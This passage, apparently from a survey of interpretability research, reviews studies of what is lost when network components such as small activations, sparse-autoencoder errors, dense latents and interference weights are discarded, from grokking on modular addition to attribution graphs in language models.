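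Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations may also make a network harder to fool by keeping it away from the sharp corners that make raw gradients speckled. Take a unit that computes $\max(0, x + m)$, where $x$ is an ordinary activation between −1 and 1. If $m$ is 0, the corner is at $x = 0$, and a small change to the input can cross it. If a massive activation makes $m$ 100, the sum is always positive and the unit behaves linearly.

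Setting the four largest activations of a small vision transformer to zero reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack with slightly altered images from 39.8% to 21.9%. It also raised the number of corners near each image from about 48 to 62. Zeroing four random activations changed little, but this is a weak control because most activations are already close to zero. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4%, when the largest activations were zeroed, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the network. Setting the large activations to their averages would be a better test, because the robustness should survive if their size keeps the network away from its corners.

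## Dropping small components of activations

Researchers describe a network by the largest components of its activations and discard the many small ones more often than they hide massive activations. This is safe only if the network doesn't depend on the small components. Researchers have tested whether it does in networks ranging from a tiny one that adds numbers to large language models.

### Addition on a circle

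In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 70 and 60, the right answer is 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorised these but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it learned to answer almost all of them. Researchers call this delayed learning "grokking".

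The method the network learned is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock:

1. It converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for a few whole numbers $k$.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
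3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$S_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With $k = 35$, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right one. The main network used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

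These five key frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 5% was necessary.

### Keeping and removing the same frequencies

To find out, Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in one test and removed only those in another. They measured the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The other four networks in the table had the same design but different random starting weights, and each used three or four key frequencies:

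| Network | Unchanged | Only key frequencies kept | Only key frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.27 |
| Second | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 6.5 |
| Third | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 11 |
| Fourth | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 6.7 |
| Fifth | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 6.8 |

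(For the main network these are edits to the last hidden units, and for the others edits to the output scores.)

Dropping everything but the key frequencies slightly improved the networks. Dropping the key frequencies made them worse than guessing.

Either test alone could have misled us. Suppose a network computed the sum in two separate ways. If we kept only the first method, the network would still work, and we might dismiss the second as noise. Removing the first method would reveal the mistake, because the network would still work without it. Now suppose the network needed the key frequencies and other parts as well. Removing the key frequencies would ruin its performance, and we might conclude that they were the whole mechanism. Keeping only them would reveal that mistake, because the network would fail. In these networks, the key frequencies are enough to give the right answers, and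 nothing else can replace them.

The edits also avoid a common problem with removal, which is that later layers can malfunction when they receive unfamiliar values. Nanda and colleagues made the edits at a point followed by at most a simple linear step.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats both tests on addition with 31 numbers. To check whether any handful of frequencies would do, it adds a control that keeps or removes the same number of frequencies chosen at random. It also found that the number needed depends on how a network learns. With the usual training method, the strongest 6.7 frequencies on average were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy, compared with 9.3 under another learning rule. Because 31 numbers allow only 15 frequencies besides a constant, there was much less to discard than in Nanda's main network, which used five out of 56.

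Which components counted as noise also changed during training. For about the first 1,400 passes, Nanda's main network answered its training examples without the key frequencies, using memorised answers spread across all the other frequencies. It gradually switched to the key frequencies over the next 8,000 passes, and shed the memorised answers only after that. Keeping only the five key frequencies at pass 1,400 would have discarded everything the network was using.

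### Brackets in new arrangements

Nanda and colleagues could test every input their network could receive. Most networks also receive new kinds of input, and a simplification that works on familiar data may fail on those. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this first with transformers that match brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]".

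The transformers had two layers and learned from 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The first layer worked out how deeply nested each position was. The second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open, by comparing queries with keys, each a list of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways:

- They kept only the main directions in which the keys and queries varied across 1,000 training sequences.
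- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They left the keys and queries alone but gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position.

When the arrangement of brackets was familiar and only the types were new, four of the 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the full network's predictions. With new arrangements, the full network was still almost always right, but the simplified versions' predictions differed considerably from its own. When the nesting was deeper than in training, the full network was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did poorly on some cases at depths of 11 and 12 that the full network got right.

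The third simplification matched the full network on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only this version would have expected the full network to handle deeper nesting better than it did.

Friedman and colleagues traced part of the problem to the main directions, which clearly encoded whether a depth was odd or even but encoded the depth itself less exactly. The simplified network therefore tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. This rarely changed the answer on familiar sequences.

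They then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. When they cut one head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified version agreed with the original 75% of the time on such words in Java and as little as 61% of the time in another language. This head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

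These networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole mechanism at once might cause larger discrepancies.

### Small variance and large effects

An example with two activations shows how a simplification can be perfect on familiar data and wrong on new data. Suppose one activation records an animal's outline and the other its fur. In every familiar photograph they are 3 and 0.3 for a cat, and −3 and −0.3 for a dog. The network's score is

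$$S = \frac{\text{outline}}{3} + 2 \cdot \frac{\text{fur}}{0.3}$$

and it answers "cat" if $S$ is positive. All the familiar activations lie on one line, so a single component captures 100% of their variance, and a network that keeps only this component gives exactly the same scores.

Now we show the network an animal with a cat's outline and a dog's fur:

| Network | Activations | Score | Label |
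|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3, −0.3 | −1 | dog |
| One component | 2.94, 0.29 | 2.94 | cat |

The simplified network moves the activations to the nearest point on the line, which replaces the dog's fur with a cat's.

We could avoid this by including such animals when we choose the components, and Friedman and colleagues think broader data might close some of the gaps they found. But the fur activation would still be small. If outline and fur varied independently, fur would account for about 1% of the variance in the activations but 80% of the variance in the score, because the next layer multiplies it by a larger weight. Keeping only the components that explain 99% of the variance in the activations would therefore discard most of what determines the label.

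Trained networks do represent features this unevenly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), by Lampinen and colleagues, examines networks that compute an easy and a difficult feature of their input. Even when a network computes both equally well, the easy feature can account for far more of the variance in its activations. To test whether this happens because networks learn the easy feature first, the researchers trained some networks on the difficult feature until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance. Part of the reason may be that a linear classifier could already decode the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

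A network can also make little use of a large component. The first layer of Nanda's main network represented six frequencies strongly, but the later layers made significant use of only five. It is therefore reasonable to test the largest components first, but size alone doesn't show whether the network uses a component.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The main directions of variation are a poor description of a language model because of superposition, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping features. An autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$, converts it into a much longer list $h$ in which nearly all the values are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

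$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. One common version keeps only the $k$ largest values, and another keeps those above a learned threshold. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ while keeping few components active. Ideally, each component corresponds to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

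The error is $x - \hat{x}$. When researchers drop it, by running the rest of the model on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, the model gets worse at predicting the next word. An early comparison found that dropping the error made predictions worse than random changes of the same size did. Later work found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another, so dropping the error may be no worse than other changes in directions the model uses.

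*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tests whether the error has any structure by trying to predict it from the original activations with a linear formula. In autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, whereas it could not have predicted pure noise.

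Some of this could be because reconstructions tend to be too small, in this case by about 10%. If the error were simply a tenth of $x$, we could predict it perfectly, but the predicted error would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with $x$. The actual value was around 0.5.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. They trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and found components that were harder to interpret. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as autoencoders grew, if the number of active components was held fixed. They suspect that the linear part contains features that a larger autoencoder would learn, but that the nonlinear part mostly does not. If so, larger autoencoders won't get rid of the error.

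They also put each part back separately to see how much of the lost performance it restored. Both helped roughly in proportion to their size, even though the nonlinear part is harder to interpret than the other part, which we might one day explain.

### Components that are active too often

Researchers may also want to discard components that an autoencoder does find. Most of these components are active on very few words, as intended, but some are active on 10% to 50% of words. These dense components are hard to interpret. Many researchers suspected they were defects of the training method, and some changed the training to suppress them.

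Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They erased all the directions the dense components described from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense components. When they instead erased the directions of an equal number of ordinary components, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The dense components therefore come from the model's activations, not from the training of the autoencoder.

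This doesn't show that the model uses those directions, so they also examined what the components do. Some track how far a word is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction. In one of the last layers, about a fifth of the dense components raise or lower the scores of many words that begin with the same letter.

A third group has almost no direct effect on which word the model predicts, because the final weights shrink those directions to almost nothing. But removing one pair of these components made the model's predictions more confident. This seems to happen because a rescaling step divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose the activations are 3 in a direction that directly affects the prediction and 4 in one that doesn't. Their overall size is 5, so rescaling turns the 3 into 3/5, or 0.6. If we remove the 4, the 3 becomes 3/3,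 or 1, and the prediction becomes more extreme. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues froze the rescaling step, most of the effect disappeared.

Anyone who mapped only the direct effects on words would call this pair of components noise. Other components in the group had little effect even on confidence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense components, and they think some of the rest may be mixtures of several sparse features.

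### Error nodes in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, presents a method that keeps the error visible. The method draws a graph of the features involved when a language model produces a particular word. These features come from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations.

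If they replace those layers with the transcoder and ignore the error, their largest version for a small model predicts the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or gave its prediction a probability above 80%. To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they therefore add the error back at each step. The result matches the original model exactly, and the added amounts appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, because nobody knows how the model computed it.

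The exact match doesn't show that the features are right, because a transcoder whose features were all wrong would match equally well if the error nodes supplied the difference. The important measure is how much of the explanation consists of features and how much of errors.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They first calculate the share $A_{ij}$ of node $i$'s input that comes directly from node $j$. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

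$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

If a feature supplies half of the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the output, the first has an influence of 0.2 along that path. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, so it doesn't discard a node just because its activation is small. In one version, negative inputs count as much as positive ones, so a feature that makes the chosen word less likely can stay in the graph.

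The team also reports how much each graph leaves out. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors, and it counts everything they prune as error. These are the results for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
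| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A blurred attribution map has no such score. But the score measures completeness within the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To check, the team changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The same changes had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

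The method also smooths away some mechanisms without creating any error. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer find a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer lets a feature affect all later layers directly, so it merges the chain into a single early step. This makes the graph much easier to read, but misrepresents the original model if that model contains the chain.

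As with the bracket-matching networks, unusual inputs cause the most trouble. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused. But almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why it refused, though an auditor would at least see that the explanation was missing.

### Weights that exist because of crowding

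Researchers would also like to describe a model in a way that holds for all prompts, instead of one prompt at a time. This requires knowing how strongly each feature affects every other feature, which superposition makes hard to determine. In the earlier example where cats and cars shared a unit, the weight of −1 from cars to the cat score existed only because there were too few units to give each its own.

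*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal, preliminary note, discusses two ways to define such weights. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's weights and the ideal weights it would have if it had room for every feature. In the example, the ideal weight from cars to cats is zero, so the whole −1 is interference. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone does not make the loss worse.

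Olah and colleagues first trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. In two such networks with different random starts, only the useful weights matched. These were also clearly larger than the interference weights, so discarding small weights would have removed the interference. But in a more realistic network with a more complicated task, useful and interference weights were similar in size. The researchers write that things would be much easier "if we could just ignore small weights".

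They think people checking a model's aims can probably ignore interference weights, though they say this needs serious scrutiny. People studying adversarial examples may need those weights, since interference is one suspected cause of such examples.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between words or parts of words, positions, features and outputs. The text fragment "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", had its strongest connection to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

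They scored connections in two ways. A connection's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. This is expensive to measure, so they also estimated its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions for better or worse:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the connection adds to the score of each possible next word, and the variance weights each word by its predicted probability $p$. Suppose one connection adds 5 to the score of a word with a probability of one in a million, which gives it an effectiveness of about 0.00001. Another connection adds only 0.5, but to a word with a probability of 30%, so its effectiveness is about 0.026. The second connection is about 2,000 times more effective even though it adds a tenth as much to the score.

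Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Effectiveness better indicated whether a connection was helpful. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were still a mix of helpful and harmful. Discarding connections by effectiveness also did far better than discarding them by size. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, so the model gave the right word about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07.

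Even so, the resulting model wasn't simple. In a random sample, 47.6% of the connections had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that they probably divided the model into features the wrong way, and that a better division might leave fewer useful connections.

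Another approach is to train models whose weights are mostly zero from the start, so there is less to discard. Turner and colleagues mention a replication by Drori, who found that the mechanisms people extract from such models can be small and easy to read but still unfaithful to what the model computes.

Both of their scores are averages over ordinary text. The held-out text for testing pruning came from the same collection as the training text, so it is closer to Friedman's familiar bracket arrangements than to the new ones. A connection that matters only for rare inputs, such as a disguised request for malware, could have an average effectiveness close to zero and be among the first pruned.
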